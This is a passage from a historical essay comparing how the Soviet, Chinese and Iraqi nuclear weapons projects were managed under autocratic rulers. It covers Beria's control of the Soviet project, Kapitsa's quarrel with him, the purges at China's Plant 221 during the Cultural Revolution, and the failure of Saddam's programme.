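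### Physicists trained in a more open country

Intelligence and talent achieved little until 1945, when Stalin gave the project first claim on the country's resources. In late 1942, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000), Kurchatov had studied more than 200 intelligence reports on almost every aspect of the American project.

But the project depended on physicists the state had been investing in for a generation, and Stalin could not have produced them by decree. Kojevnikov writes in *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* (2013) that the early Soviet government gave research a much larger share of its budget than was typical elsewhere. Until the mid-1930s it also let scientists travel. An earlier paper of his, *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov 1991), lists young physicists who went to Cambridge sponsored by Pyotr Kapitsa, who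 was working there. They included Khariton, the future Nobel laureate Lev Landau, and two future heads of the physics institute in Kharkov. By 1938 Stalin had cut off such contacts.

The project therefore drew on skills people had acquired when the country was more open. In 1945, Soviet teams captured the German uranium project's papers and found that the Soviet reactor calculations were in some respects more advanced. The new university faculties later supplied many graduates, but the people who taught and led them came from the earlier period. An autocrat who closes his country can rely on people trained earlier for perhaps one career before he finds out whether he can replace them.

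### German uranium, German specialists and prisoners

In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had about seven tons of uranium oxide, far too little for a reactor. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to look for more in occupied Germany. At a former paint works in Berlin, a bookkeeper directed them to a building that had been used for uranium experiments. The plant's records showed that a company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium somewhere. Military counter-intelligence interrogated a manager, who named the town of Neustadt. Germany had about twenty towns of that name, ten in the Soviet zone. In the tenth, they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a tannery.

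With other finds, the total came to about 300 tons of uranium compounds, according to a 1946 report by Kurchatov. Khariton later said that Kurchatov believed this had saved a year. Speakers at the 1996 reunion mentioned a smaller stock of 45 tonnes, but also a saving of perhaps a year. Oleynikov thinks the German uranium may have been the most important factor in speeding up the project. This year cannot simply be added to the time saved by spying, because a stolen bomb design would have gone unused while the project lacked uranium.

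Domestic mining eventually solved the uranium shortage, but too late to fuel the first reactor. More than 250 teams searched the country for deposits, some 63,000 people worked in mining, and the national uranium stock grew from 5 tonnes in 1945 to 6,800 in 1955. Only a state that could override its other needs could do this so soon after the war.

German uranium mattered more to the 1949 test than German scientists did. The physicist Manfred von Ardenne recalled that Beria told him in 1945 to build the bomb. He realised that if he did, he would know too much ever to be allowed home, so he suggested that his institute enrich uranium while the Russians built the weapon. The committee agreed after half an hour's discussion.

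Most of the leading German groups therefore worked on enrichment, which contributed nothing to a plutonium bomb. Nikolaus Riehl was an exception, because he was an expert on uranium metal and the Soviets wanted him for their uranium factory. German teams later designed filters that could more than double the output of a gaseous diffusion plant, and several of the scientists won Stalin Prizes. Oleynikov, who worked at a Russian weapons laboratory, concludes that the Soviet Union did not need the Germans but progressed faster with their help. Artemov and Vodichev, reviewing Melnikova's book on the project's staff, call the German contribution minimal. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Oleynikov looks closely at enrichment and Melnikova at a workforce of hundreds of thousands.

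The project used prisoners mainly for construction. At Mayak, the plutonium complex in the Urals, the reactor stood in a pit 40 metres deep. Reed and Kramish put the number of workers at the site at 45,000, plus uncounted thousands of prisoners. Nobody had to recruit prisoners or house them as free workers, which must have saved time when building labour was scarce.

Forced labour also caused problems. Prisoners had little reason to work well, and managers could do little to change their attitude by offering extra food, shorter sentences or, from 1950, wages. The project's leaders replaced prisoners with soldiers and civilians when they could. Prisoners were also a security risk, because they would eventually go free. The authorities gave those whose terms ended at Mayak new, longer sentences and sent them to Siberia. A few eventually escaped abroad and told Western intelligence what they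 knew. A ruler without prison camps could presumably have hired or conscripted builders, at greater cost, but would still have needed the physicists and the uranium.

The project's first claim on resources also had limits. When Zavenyagin wanted a plant for heavy water, an alternative to graphite in reactors, Mikhail Pervukhin refused to host it at any of his chemical industry ministry's sites, even though he sat on the Special Committee himself. Zavenyagin had to build at Norilsk in the far north, where impure ammonia foamed up and blocked the equipment. The plant started in 1952, never ran reliably and closed about ten years later. The first bomb did not need heavy water, and Pervukhin might have found it harder to refuse if it had.

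### Kapitsa's letters

Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria tested how much a leading scientist could ask of the ruler. He had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when Soviet officials stopped him from returning there in 1934. They built him an institute in Moscow and bought his British equipment for it. In a 1936 letter to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, he compared Soviet science to a favourite pet or a hothouse plant that the state lavished care on without quite knowing how to look after it.

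Kapitsa wrote to Soviet leaders constantly and often got results. When the police arrested Landau in 1938, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin the same day. The police released Landau a year later, after Kapitsa vouched for him in a letter to Beria. In April 1943 Kapitsa complained to Stalin about the organisation that was failing to build his oxygen machines, and within a month he was head of a new government department for oxygen.

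Two years later Beria proposed making the head of the rival organisation, who had just denounced Kapitsa to Stalin, Kapitsa's deputy. Kapitsa was by then also a member of the Special Committee. On 3 October 1945 he wrote to Stalin that a patriarch had once stood beside the emperor, and that the state would sooner or later have to raise scientists to the patriarch's rank. He added that it was time for men like Beria to learn to respect scientists. He asked to leave both the atomic project and the oxygen department, but Stalin did not reply.

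In his letter of 25 November, Kapitsa complained that Beria held the baton but could not read the score, and he also proposed a different way to run the project. He wanted to concentrate on one route to the bomb, under one commander with a small council. Administrators' orders would need a scientist's signature to take effect. He argued that the government should choose leaders for their past achievements rather than their promises. He asked again to resign, and added in a postscript that he wanted Beria to see the letter. In December Stalin released him from the committee.

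Kapitsa objected to Beria's management and to copying the Americans, and he wanted a quicker and cheaper way to the same bomb. Admirers in the West used to credit him with refusing on moral grounds to work on nuclear weapons, but the historian David Holloway, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1990, found nothing in the newly published letters to support this. Holloway traces the story to Beria, who saw the letter and spread the rumour that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the bomb.

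Kozhevnikov goes further and suggests that Kapitsa wanted to run the project. Kapitsa complained that he felt responsible for all of it but had no power to do things his way. His rule about past achievements would have favoured him over Kurchatov, whom physicists had not considered one of the best before his appointment. On this reading, Kapitsa's two offers to resign were a bargaining tactic. Kozhevnikov presents this as an inference, and Kapitsa may simply have wanted to leave. But he had gained his own department in 1943 by writing this kind of letter, so he had reason to try it again.

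Kapitsa's plan would have removed the committee's main way of checking its experts. He thought it wasteful to have several teams work on the same problem, but Kozhevnikov suggests that Beria may have wanted the duplication to keep scientists dependent on him. Stalin would have had nobody to compare Kapitsa with if the project had followed one route under one scientific commander, with a scientist able to veto orders. The plan might still have produced a cheaper bomb, since only plutonium was ready by 1949, but in 1945 nobody could be sure which method would work first.

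Kapitsa remained head of the oxygen department for some months. In April 1946 Stalin sent him a friendly note that mentioned a possible meeting. According to Holloway, this alarmed Beria, who asked permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin is supposed to have answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." Although a government commission had just approved Kapitsa's latest oxygen machine with minor reservations, the government ordered a wider inquiry and added three engineers whom Kapitsa regarded as his scientific opponents. In August, Stalin signed a decree dismissing him from the department and from his own institute. Kapitsa continued small experiments at his country house. In January 1950 he lost his last university post, apparently because he had missed the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday.

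No document shows Beria planning all this, and Kozhevnikov's account of his part rests on circumstantial evidence. The outcome is clearer. Kapitsa insulted the head of the secret police in writing and survived because Stalin saw some use in keeping him alive, but he lost his place in the project by asking for authority over it.

### The physics conference of March 1949

In August 1948, with Stalin's approval, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had genetics condemned at a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy. Lysenko rejected the established theory of heredity and promised better harvests. Physicists could see that their field might be next. Officials began to prepare a similar conference on physics for March 1949.

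Kozhevnikov, who used the conference's records, describes it as partly a revolt of university physicists, especially in Moscow, against the dominance of their colleagues in the Academy of Sciences. Some of them took up the ideological slogans of the time to get rid of rivals. They meant to attack Landau and Ioffe, among others, and had put Kapitsa on a list of "cosmopolites". Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, had to give the main speech. The earliest of its four surviving versions named no Soviet physicist and complained only that publishers translated Western physics books without pointing out their philosophical errors. Members of the organising committee demanded more, and Vavilov gave way.

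The conference never met. Officials postponed it and did not set another date. Kozhevnikov thinks this was "probably" because Kurchatov intervened.

Physicists later told a more dramatic story, in which Beria asked Kurchatov whether relativity and quantum mechanics contradicted Marxist philosophy, and Kurchatov answered that if the state gave them up, it would have to give up the bomb as well. Beria told Stalin, who ordered the conference cancelled and remarked that they could always shoot the physicists later. Surviving records confirm the preparations, the intended victims and the cancellation, but not this conversation or Stalin's reasons. The circumstances fit the story, since the bomb was months from its test and Ioffe sat on the project's scientific council. But the Academy's physicists also had better connections than their accusers, and might have stopped the conference without Stalin's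 help. The story also flatters physicists, because it credits the bomb they built with saving their science.

Whoever cancelled the conference, geneticists had no comparable protector. Their accuser, Lysenko, also offered Stalin something he wanted. If Lysenko's methods failed, he could blame the weather or careless farmers, and years might pass before anyone proved him wrong. The physicists' accusers had no bomb to offer, and nobody could have explained away a bomb that did not explode. Stalin may have been equally ignorant of both sciences, but a mistake about physics would have become obvious much sooner.

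The atomic project even employed a geneticist, Nikolai Timofeyev-Resovsky. Soviet troops had arrested him in Berlin, where he had worked for nearly twenty years. The authorities sent him to a labour camp, then moved him to a closed laboratory in the Urals, where he headed research on the effects of radiation on living things. Oleynikov suspects that the laboratory existed partly to find work for people the police already held. The project evidently protected people it could use, whatever happened to their subject elsewhere. The campaign also harmed physics, whose only Soviet journal in English closed in 1947.

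### What the project did to people at Mayak

Liya Sokhina arrived at Mayak in 1948 with a new chemistry degree. At the 1996 reunion she described sweeping plutonium oxide from the rafters with a brush and bag, without a mask or gloves. Plutonium can catch fire in air, and small explosions had scattered it through the building. About 80% of her colleagues were women. She said they often received 100 rad of radiation in a year and that many died in the 1950s.

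In 1949 more than 30% of the staff at the plant that extracted the plutonium received between 100 and 400 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. That was 20 to 80 times the American limit for workers when Reed and Kramish wrote, which was 5 rad a year. Sokhina nevertheless spoke of those years with pride. The war had ended only three years earlier, she recalled, and the country depended on them.

The danger extended beyond the staff. Mayak discharged radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream relied on for water. In 1957 a store of liquid radioactive waste exploded at the site, in what Guth and colleagues call the largest Soviet nuclear accident before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Stalin had died four years before the explosion, so the habits formed under him had outlasted him. In *Soviet Nuclear Technoscience*, Guth, Gestwa and colleagues (2019) write that Soviet officials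 "recklessly overlooked" the dangers of nuclear technology and thought more carefully only after something had gone wrong.

Stalin could tell whether a reactor had started on time and whether a bomb had exploded. Managers set deadlines to match his birthday and other symbolic dates, not by when the work would be safe. Cancers and poisoned rivers appeared later, in places he never visited, and no manager lost his post because of them. The project was therefore competent at what Stalin measured, but it was not especially efficient with plutonium. According to Sokhina, only 40% of the metal ended up in finished parts, and much of the rest went out as waste or settled on the ceiling as dust.

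Ignorance of radiation was part of the cause, and American plutonium plants also polluted their surroundings, so autocracy is not the only explanation. But the Soviet leadership sometimes kept out people who would have raised objections. It excluded senior naval officers from the building of nuclear submarines, and Reed and Kramish say it did so because the navy was fussy about safety, not to keep the work secret. The submarines went on to have dozens of fires, and many crewmen fell sick. The atomic project's independence allowed it to ignore party officials and ministries, as well as anyone who might have spoken for the people it harmed.

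### After Beria

Stalin, who had wanted the project, died in March 1953. That summer his successors arrested Beria, who had run and protected it, because they feared him as a rival. They had him shot before the end of the year. Brazil's development bank declined after losing its protector, and the Soviet space programme later lost momentum when Khrushchev fell.

The atomic project did not decline after Beria's arrest. Within weeks, on 12 August 1953, it tested its first bomb to get a substantial part of its power from nuclear fusion. By then a new ministry, deliberately given the dull name Medium Machine Building, had taken over its work. The government abolished the plenipotentiaries who had watched over the project's staff, and gave the party more say in appointments through a political department inside the ministry. But according to Artemov and Vodichev, the ministry's leaders kept to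 the old staffing policy in practice.

The project probably survived Beria's fall because everyone competing to succeed Stalin wanted the weapon, whereas Korolev's crewed spaceflights depended much more on one leader's enthusiasm. Beria's rivals had quarrelled with him over his police and ambition, and could remove him without removing the physicists. By 1953 the atomic project had its own factories, towns and university faculties, which a new minister could run without Beria's personal access to the ruler. Guth and colleagues describe how the project changed from an emergency effort into a regular industry from the mid-1950s.

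Kapitsa wrote to the new head of government, Georgy Malenkov, in July 1953 to ask for his former status, and got his institute back in January 1955. Meanwhile, the atomic project had moved on to a more powerful kind of hydrogen bomb, in which one nuclear explosion sets off a second stage. The project tested it on 22 November 1955, more than two years after Beria's arrest.

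## China's bomb and missile programmes during the Cultural Revolution

Mao Zedong had ordered China's weapons programme, but it came under attack during the Cultural Revolution, a campaign he launched in May 1966. Students known as Red Guards, and rival factions in many workplaces, attacked officials and educated people as enemies of socialism. China had tested its first atomic bomb nineteen months before the campaign began and was designing a hydrogen bomb.

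### Soviet aid and Zhou's commission

American nuclear threats during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55 persuaded Mao that China needed its own bomb, according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised him a prototype bomb and a short-range missile. Soviet engineers also helped to build a weapons base, which the Chinese called Plant 221, in the western province of Qinghai. The Nuclear Museum describes the base as a replica of the closed city where Soviet designers worked. To clear the site, officials expelled up to 9,000 Tibetan and Mongolian herders, and hundreds died on the march, according to a policeman who investigated in 1963 and whom Buckley and Wu (2018) interviewed for *Where China Built Its Bomb, Dark Memories Haunt the Ruins*.

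In June 1959 the Soviet government wrote that it would not hand over the prototype. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the decision to Khrushchev's alarm at Mao's willingness to contemplate a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. Soviet experts left in August 1960.

Their departure led China to build a uranium bomb first. According to Beijing's official history of the industry, excerpted in the US government translation *Selections From 'China Today'* (JPRS, 1988), the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was nearly complete when the experts left, while the plutonium reactor was only a concrete slab. The nuclear ministry, officially the Second Ministry of Machine Building, therefore suspended work on plutonium and moved its people and materials to uranium. The Soviets were also supposed to supply the uranium gas that the Lanzhou plant needed, so two institutes set up makeshift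 production lines within months while builders worked on the proper factory. The staff called this "riding a donkey in search of a horse". The Lanzhou plant produced its first bomb-grade uranium in January 1964.

The standard English history of the programme is *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, Soviet help was critical at the start, but the Chinese did most of the work without it. The state of the two production lines in 1960 supports both claims.

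Marshal Nie Rongzhen had supervised the nuclear ministry since 1958 as head of a commission for defence science. He had to defend the programme while at least 30 million people starved in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. In July 1961 the party's Central Committee gave the nuclear ministry a sanatorium, its own account for medical supplies and military transport for all its freight, according to a document in the Wilson Center's archive. Senior officials still disagreed in 1961–62 about whether to go on, according to Wikipedia's *Two Bombs, One Satellite*. The leadership settled the matter in November 1962 by setting up a fifteen-member Central Special Commission, with seven vice-premiers and seven ministers under the premier, Zhou Enlai.

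Like Stalin's Special Committee, the commission could overrule any ministry, but its chairman did not run the secret police. Zhou followed the work closely. According to a book extract in ThePrint, Zhang Aiping, the general in charge, reported to him directly over a special telephone line from the test site to his office. In September 1964 the commission debated whether to test that autumn or wait until spring, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

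Many of the leading scientists had trained abroad. Qian Xuesen, who guided the missile programme, had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California before he came under suspicion in the McCarthy era and returned to China. Deng Jiaxian, whose division designed the first atomic bomb, had a doctorate from Purdue University in Indiana, and the missile metallurgist Yao Tongbin had one from Birmingham in England. These men had given up good prospects abroad to work for Mao. After 1966, accusers could use their foreign training against them.

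### A design chosen five months before the campaign

*The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) reconstructs the next stage from Chinese memoirs, blogs and official publications. At the end of 1960, the nuclear ministry set up a small group at a separate institute to study hydrogen bombs, so that the atomic bomb's designers could finish their work undisturbed. The two teams merged in January 1965. Mao had complained that three more years was too slow, and the ministry set 1968 as its target.

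The designers first lost time on two foreign ideas. One was the Soviet "layer cake", in which layers of fusion fuel surround an atomic bomb. Nobody has established how the Chinese got it. The other resembled an abandoned American scheme. Some accounts suggest that it came from Klaus Fuchs, the spy who had given Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, because he met a Chinese physicist in East Germany in 1959. Neither design could produce a true hydrogen bomb. The fragments of information that reached China therefore misled its designers, whereas stolen information had kept Soviet designers out of dead ends.

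In September 1965 the physicist Yu Min took more than fifty researchers to Shanghai to use a computer there, with orders to improve the "layer cake" bomb design. One day the computer predicted an explosion of three megatons, but only because a programmer had mistakenly entered twenty times too much fusion fuel. The error suggested that the fuel had to be much denser. Yu worked out how to use the energy of an atomic bomb to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel before it burned, and calculations in early November showed that this would work.

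At a meeting in December 1965, Liu Xiyao, a deputy minister, adopted Yu's design as the main plan and kept the layer cake as a backup. Yu later said that this quick decision had kept the Cultural Revolution from delaying the bomb. The 1967 success is therefore weaker evidence for the protection of scientists than it appears, because the hardest intellectual work was finished before they needed protection.

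### Who gave the orders, and whether people obeyed

In March 1966 Zhou approved a test in which a missile would carry a live nuclear warhead over populated parts of China. The first emergency came that autumn, when Red Guards were seizing trains all over the country. *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (Kulacki 2015) recounts from Chinese histories that managers in Qinghai telephoned Zhou and begged him to stop the Red Guards from taking the train that was to carry the warheads. Nie also asked Zhou for an order banning wall posters, mass protests and "struggle sessions" (public meetings at which crowds denounced and abused the accused) throughout the nuclear complex. The missile flew on schedule on 27 October.

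These histories come from a state that keeps its archives closed, and one of them is Nie's own autobiography, so they are likely to flatter him and Zhou. Their account of the train is still believable because it shows the two men as anxious and dependent on last-minute telephone calls. The ban on political struggle was much less effective than the protection of the test. Plant 221 had its own purges, interrogations and factional fights, according to Buckley and Wu.

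The hydrogen bomb's designers kept working partly because they wanted to beat France. In January 1967 one of their leaders guessed that France would test a hydrogen bomb that year, and the ministry moved its own test forward from 1 October to 1 July. "Being ahead of France" became a slogan, and Zhang reports that it eased the quarrels that had begun among the theorists. The South China Morning Post's *How China's 'father of 2 bombs' only emerged from the shadows* gives some of the credit to Deng Jiaxian, who tried to stay out of politics and won over the factions. China tested the bomb on 17 June 1967, with a yield of 3.3 megatons, and France tested its first in August 1968.

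Order broke down more seriously in the missile ministry, the Seventh Ministry of Machine Building, which split into two large factions. On 23 April 1967 one of them attacked the other. The losing side, which had every reason to inflate the figures, reported 230 people beaten and eleven kept in hospital in *A Good Example of Persevering in Struggle by Reasoning* (Marxists Internet Archive). The army took control of the weapons ministries that year, but the factions kept fighting under its supervision. On 8 June 1968 members of the rival faction beat Yao Tongbin to death.

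Zhou reportedly responded by having officials list important specialists to be guarded, by force if necessary. The list came too late for Yao. Zhao Jiuzhang, the scientist who had urged the government in 1964 to resume work on a satellite, killed himself later in 1968.

A project to build a reactor for nuclear submarines received help from senior leaders. Construction of a prototype on land began in September 1965. Two years later, workers had finished only the earth and rock work for the main building, and none of the fourteen laboratories. In August 1967 the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, sent a special letter telling everyone on the project to cooperate and finish the job. The letter was evidently not enough, because the project got a new headquarters the following March, and on 18 July 1968 Mao ordered soldiers to help with construction. By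 the end of 1969 ten of the laboratories were producing results.

Unlike Beria, Zhou and Nie could not arrest those who obstructed them. Radicals in the laboratories challenged Nie's leadership, according to Kulacki. Both men had to rely on Mao's authority against people who were also acting in Mao's name. The measure with the clearest effect on a stalled project was backed by an order from Mao himself.

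### What was late, and by how much

The table compares plans with results for the projects whose dates are known. The dates for every project except the satellite come from Zhang, Kulacki and the official history.

| Project | Plan | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile test with a live warhead | Approved in March 1966 | 27 October 1966 | None known |
| Reduced-yield hydrogen bomb | Late 1966 | 28 December 1966 | Design work slipped, but the test was on time |
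| Full-yield hydrogen bomb | End of 1967 or early 1968 | 17 June 1967 | About six months early |
| Plutonium for weapons | Expected in 1968 | Pilot extraction plant running in September 1968 | Little or none |
| Submarine reactor on land | By 1970 | Full power on 30 July 1970 | Almost two years lost at the start, later recovered |
| First satellite | Project began in August 1965 | 24 April 1970 | Unclear |

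China went from its first atomic bomb to a full-scale, two-stage hydrogen bomb in 32 months, while the Soviet Union took more than six years.

The table makes the programme look more successful than it was, because projects that the campaign stopped or crippled are less likely to have a published completion date. The campaign seems to have disrupted work on missiles more than work on bombs. In September 1968 the CIA (1968) reported that China was taking longer to develop modern weapons than had seemed likely a few years before, and that some of the delay was "almost certainly" due to the Cultural Revolution, but it did not estimate how much. It was comparing China's progress with American expectations rather than Chinese plans, and it thought design errors or a change of missile design might explain some of what it saw at the test range.

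Even so, the weapons programmes did far better than most Chinese science. The CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution*, which also describes damage to nuclear installations, found that the number of publications Chinese readers could subscribe to fell from 650 in 1966 to 58 in 1968. No Chinese scientific journal had reached Britain since October 1966. The bomb programme still qualified as a pocket of effectiveness because the standard is relative, and a laboratory that lost months of work was doing well in a country where much research had stopped.

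### The purge at Plant 221

The worst persecution of the bomb's builders came after they had succeeded. Zhao reports that between 1969 and 1971 the authorities persecuted about 80% of the managers at the nuclear base and about 90% of its senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. Interrogators accused many of them of forming secret groups to carry out sabotage and assassinations. Wei Shijie, a physicist who worked there, told Buckley and Wu that officials detained about 4,000 people in the nuclear project, and that about 50 were executed, beaten to death or driven to suicide. He watched interrogators club Qian Jin, one of the plant's top scientists, who died a few days later.

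These numbers are uncertain because Wei is a survivor recalling events half a century later, and Zhao's essay, which is partly a review of Wei's autobiographical novel, may not be an independent source. The two accounts are compatible, however. Up to 30,000 people lived at Plant 221 at its peak, so a purge that detained 4,000 could have reached nearly everyone senior while leaving most workers and guards alone. Mao's officials turned on the people who were hardest to replace, unlike Stalin's project, which had treated easily replaceable people most harshly.

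The timing fits poorly with the theory that foreign danger protects able people. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border, Mao feared a Soviet nuclear strike, and the party told the country to prepare for nuclear war. Both Mattingly's promotion records and McMahon and Slantchev's model suggest that able people should have been safer at such a time. But the Soviet Union had helped to build Plant 221 and had advised its staff. The border crisis therefore made the bomb's builders more suspect as well as making the bomb more valuable, and at this plant the suspicion outweighed the bomb's value.

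It may also have mattered that China had a working hydrogen bomb by then. Losing Yu Min before June 1967 could have left Mao without the weapon, but afterwards a factory could keep producing the existing design. Bai and Zhou find that Mao's officials replaced able subordinates once an emergency had passed, which would fit this explanation, although in 1969 only the scientific emergency had passed. If the explanation is right, scientists are safest while their work is unfinished. The army's control of the nuclear ministry did not save the staff either. Soldiers could keep a site running and keep Red Guards out, but they could also hold staff prisoner when the accusations came from the authorities themselves.

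The table does not show the losses at Plant 221 because the later entries are a reactor, a chemical plant and a satellite, which other organisations built. Mao could let his officials ruin Plant 221, which had already produced results, while protecting the project he wanted next.

### Did the weapons programme create its own way of managing technology?

China's leaders developed a military approach to technology between 1950 and 1969, when the foreign threat was greatest. In *China's Techno-Warriors*, Feigenbaum (2003) tries to explain why they kept its policies and management methods when the country was perhaps safer than at any time since the 1840s. According to the Belfer Center's abstract of the book, the approach became part of the leaders' ideology, their economic policy and the way they organised the state. In 1987, for instance, Qian Xuesen told colleagues to prepare for a century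 of "intellectual warfare".

The weapons programme worked differently from the rest of the Chinese economy. A commission ranked above the ministries, the programme received supplies first, and the designers kept a backup in case the main idea failed. Scientists could also change the plan, as Yu Min did when he had orders to improve a different bomb. But most of these methods resembled those of the Soviet bomb project under Kurchatov, and the Chinese had learned the trade from Soviet advisers.

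The submarine reactor project belonged to the same ministry and answered to the same commission as the hydrogen bomb, but it made almost no progress for two years during the Cultural Revolution. The Central Military Commission and then Mao had to intervene to restart it, which suggests that good organisational methods worked only as long as somebody powerful enforced them.

Feigenbaum's claim about how long the approach lasted is better supported, but the managers who used it also stayed in senior posts. Zhang Aiping, who ran the 1964 test, took over Nie's commission in 1975 and became defence minister in 1982, according to NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University. Deng Jiaxian became head of the weapons design academy in 1979. These men had spent their careers in one system and may have carried its habits into the next decade whether or not those habits still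 suited the country.

Zhao reports that the nuclear programme took more than half of China's defence research budget between 1965 and 1979. That level of funding did not last under Deng Xiaoping, who became leader after Mao's death in 1976. Deng cancelled two types of tactical warhead and did not fund China's only intercontinental missile well enough to ensure it could reach the United States. In 1985 he told the armed forces to be patient.

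## Nuclear projects in Iraq, Libya and North Korea

Stalin and Mao each had a bomb within ten years of deciding to build one. Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya also wanted one and had oil money to pay for it, but both failed. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that rulers like Saddam and Gaddafi ruin their own projects because they govern through weak institutions, so nobody can stop them from interfering in work they do not understand.

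### Why nuclear projects slowed down

Hymans counts 17 states that set out to build a nuclear explosive between the 1940s and 2010. The table shows how many years each took to reach a successful test or a usable weapon, or to give up. It leaves out Iran, whose project began in 1985 by Hymans's count and had not finished when he wrote.

| Start of project | Succeeded (years needed) | Gave up (years of effort) |
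|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, Israel 15, India 10 | None |
| 1970 or later | Pakistan 18, South Africa 5, North Korea 29 | Libya 33, South Korea 8, Yugoslavia 13, Brazil 12, Iraq 9, Syria 6 |

Hymans calculates that successful nuclear weapons projects took about seven years on average before 1970 and about 17 afterwards. The second average comes from three very different projects, and without North Korea it falls to eleven and a half. The drop in the success rate is more striking, though foreign attacks helped to end two of the six failed projects. The Gulf War of 1991 stopped Iraq's project, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor site in 2007. Hymans concedes that all lists of nuclear projects are unreliable, but he finds the same trend in the other lists.

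Nuclear projects became slower even as nuclear knowledge spread. The American, Soviet and British projects succeeded when nuclear energy was new, whereas most of the states that started after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years. Inspections and export controls under the Non-Proliferation Treaty made the work harder, but Hymans argues that they became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began.

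*Botching the Bomb* (2012), an essay adapted from the book, gives a shorter version of his own explanation. A weapons project needs commitment, creative thinking and cooperation from many highly educated people. Managers can get these by providing ample resources, letting scientists decide how they work, and appealing to national pride. Managers who instead rely on greed and fear alienate their scientists, who learn to avoid attention and blame one another. A professional civil service restrains a ruler who is tempted to manage this way, but in a neopatrimonial state even technical decisions become political.

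In formal models of loyalty and competence, a ruler picks weak subordinates on purpose, whereas Hymans describes rulers who can hire excellent physicists and still waste their talent.

Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), lists ten of the 17 states as having neopatrimonial tendencies. Four of those ten got the bomb, compared with six of the other seven. This fits Hymans's theory. But Fuhrmann also considers Stalin's Soviet Union neopatrimonial, though it is not on his list, and its project was the second fastest of all. Hymans replied that institutions "are not destiny" and that exceptional people can sometimes neutralise them, as Nie Rongzhen did by protecting China's weapons scientists. This is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test, because a success in a badly governed state can always be credited to an exceptional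 manager.

### Iraq's physicists and the bombing of Osirak

Saddam took a personal interest in nuclear research. He headed Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission from 1973 to 1979, while he was vice-president, according to *Nuclear*, a volume by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that looked for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. In 1976 Iraq bought a research reactor called Osirak from France.

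His regime then arrested some of the people it needed. According to The New York Review of Books, officials ordered the torture of Hussein Shahristani, one of the programme's leaders, because they thought he had strayed from the doctrine of the ruling Baath party. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist trained in Birmingham, tried to defend him. The regime put Jafar under house arrest, where he kept trying to direct parts of the programme.

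On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak. Saddam then released Jafar and put him in charge of a new secret programme to enrich uranium. He distrusted Jafar but needed him, as Stalin had needed physicists he distrusted. According to Albright (1997) in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Jafar later told inspectors that the attack had been a good catalyst and that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without it. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) also concludes that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, although it forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route.

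Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the lighter isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and Iraq aimed to raise that share to 93%. It tried at least five methods of enrichment and worked until the late 1980s on a secret reactor to make plutonium. In 1981 its scientists chose electromagnetic separation as the main enrichment method. In this method, a magnet bends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curve more sharply, so collectors can catch them separately. The United States had used such machines to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had since published much of the technology.

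Electromagnetic separation suited Iraq, which had few experienced engineers. The machines have no fast-moving parts, Iraqi workshops could make the prototypes, and most of the equipment was not on export control lists. If one machine broke down, the others could continue. But the method is expensive, wastes uranium and needs a lot of labour. As a second choice, the scientists planned to use gaseous diffusion to produce slightly enriched uranium. Feeding this into the electromagnetic machines would have made them far more productive. The scientists judged centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, too difficult at the time.

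Saddam's interference does not seem to explain the project's slow progress. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in the roundtable, notes that Hymans's own evidence shows Saddam largely left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987. Kampani blames Jafar, who preferred an unproven ion source to the tested American design and restricted what his teams could tell one another. He also mentions Iraq's shortage of technical staff and its weak industry. Hymans answers that Saddam was a constant threat. Jafar had certainly seen what happened to Shahristani. But a scientist made the technical decisions in these years and the project still fell far behind, so professional autonomy cannot have been enough.

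### What Saddam's scientists told him

Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) uses archives and interviews to recount the history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes. Its title is a typing error that Iraqi scientists adopted as a joke because they were often unsure what they were supposed to be doing. Her summary of the book, *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), describes rulers who interfered less in their programmes, and knew much less about them, than outsiders assumed.

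In 1985 the leading Iraqi scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. They shouted at one another and reorganised the programme, but nobody was willing to tell Saddam. When they could no longer deny the delay, they blamed an agency run by Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law. This was a serious mistake, because Saddam then put Kamel in charge of them.

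Saddam realised that his scientists were not telling him everything. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer explains that he had no institution capable of auditing them. He had divided the Iraqi state among competing agencies to protect himself. Each could plausibly blame another for a delay, and scientists spent whole days in meetings doing so.

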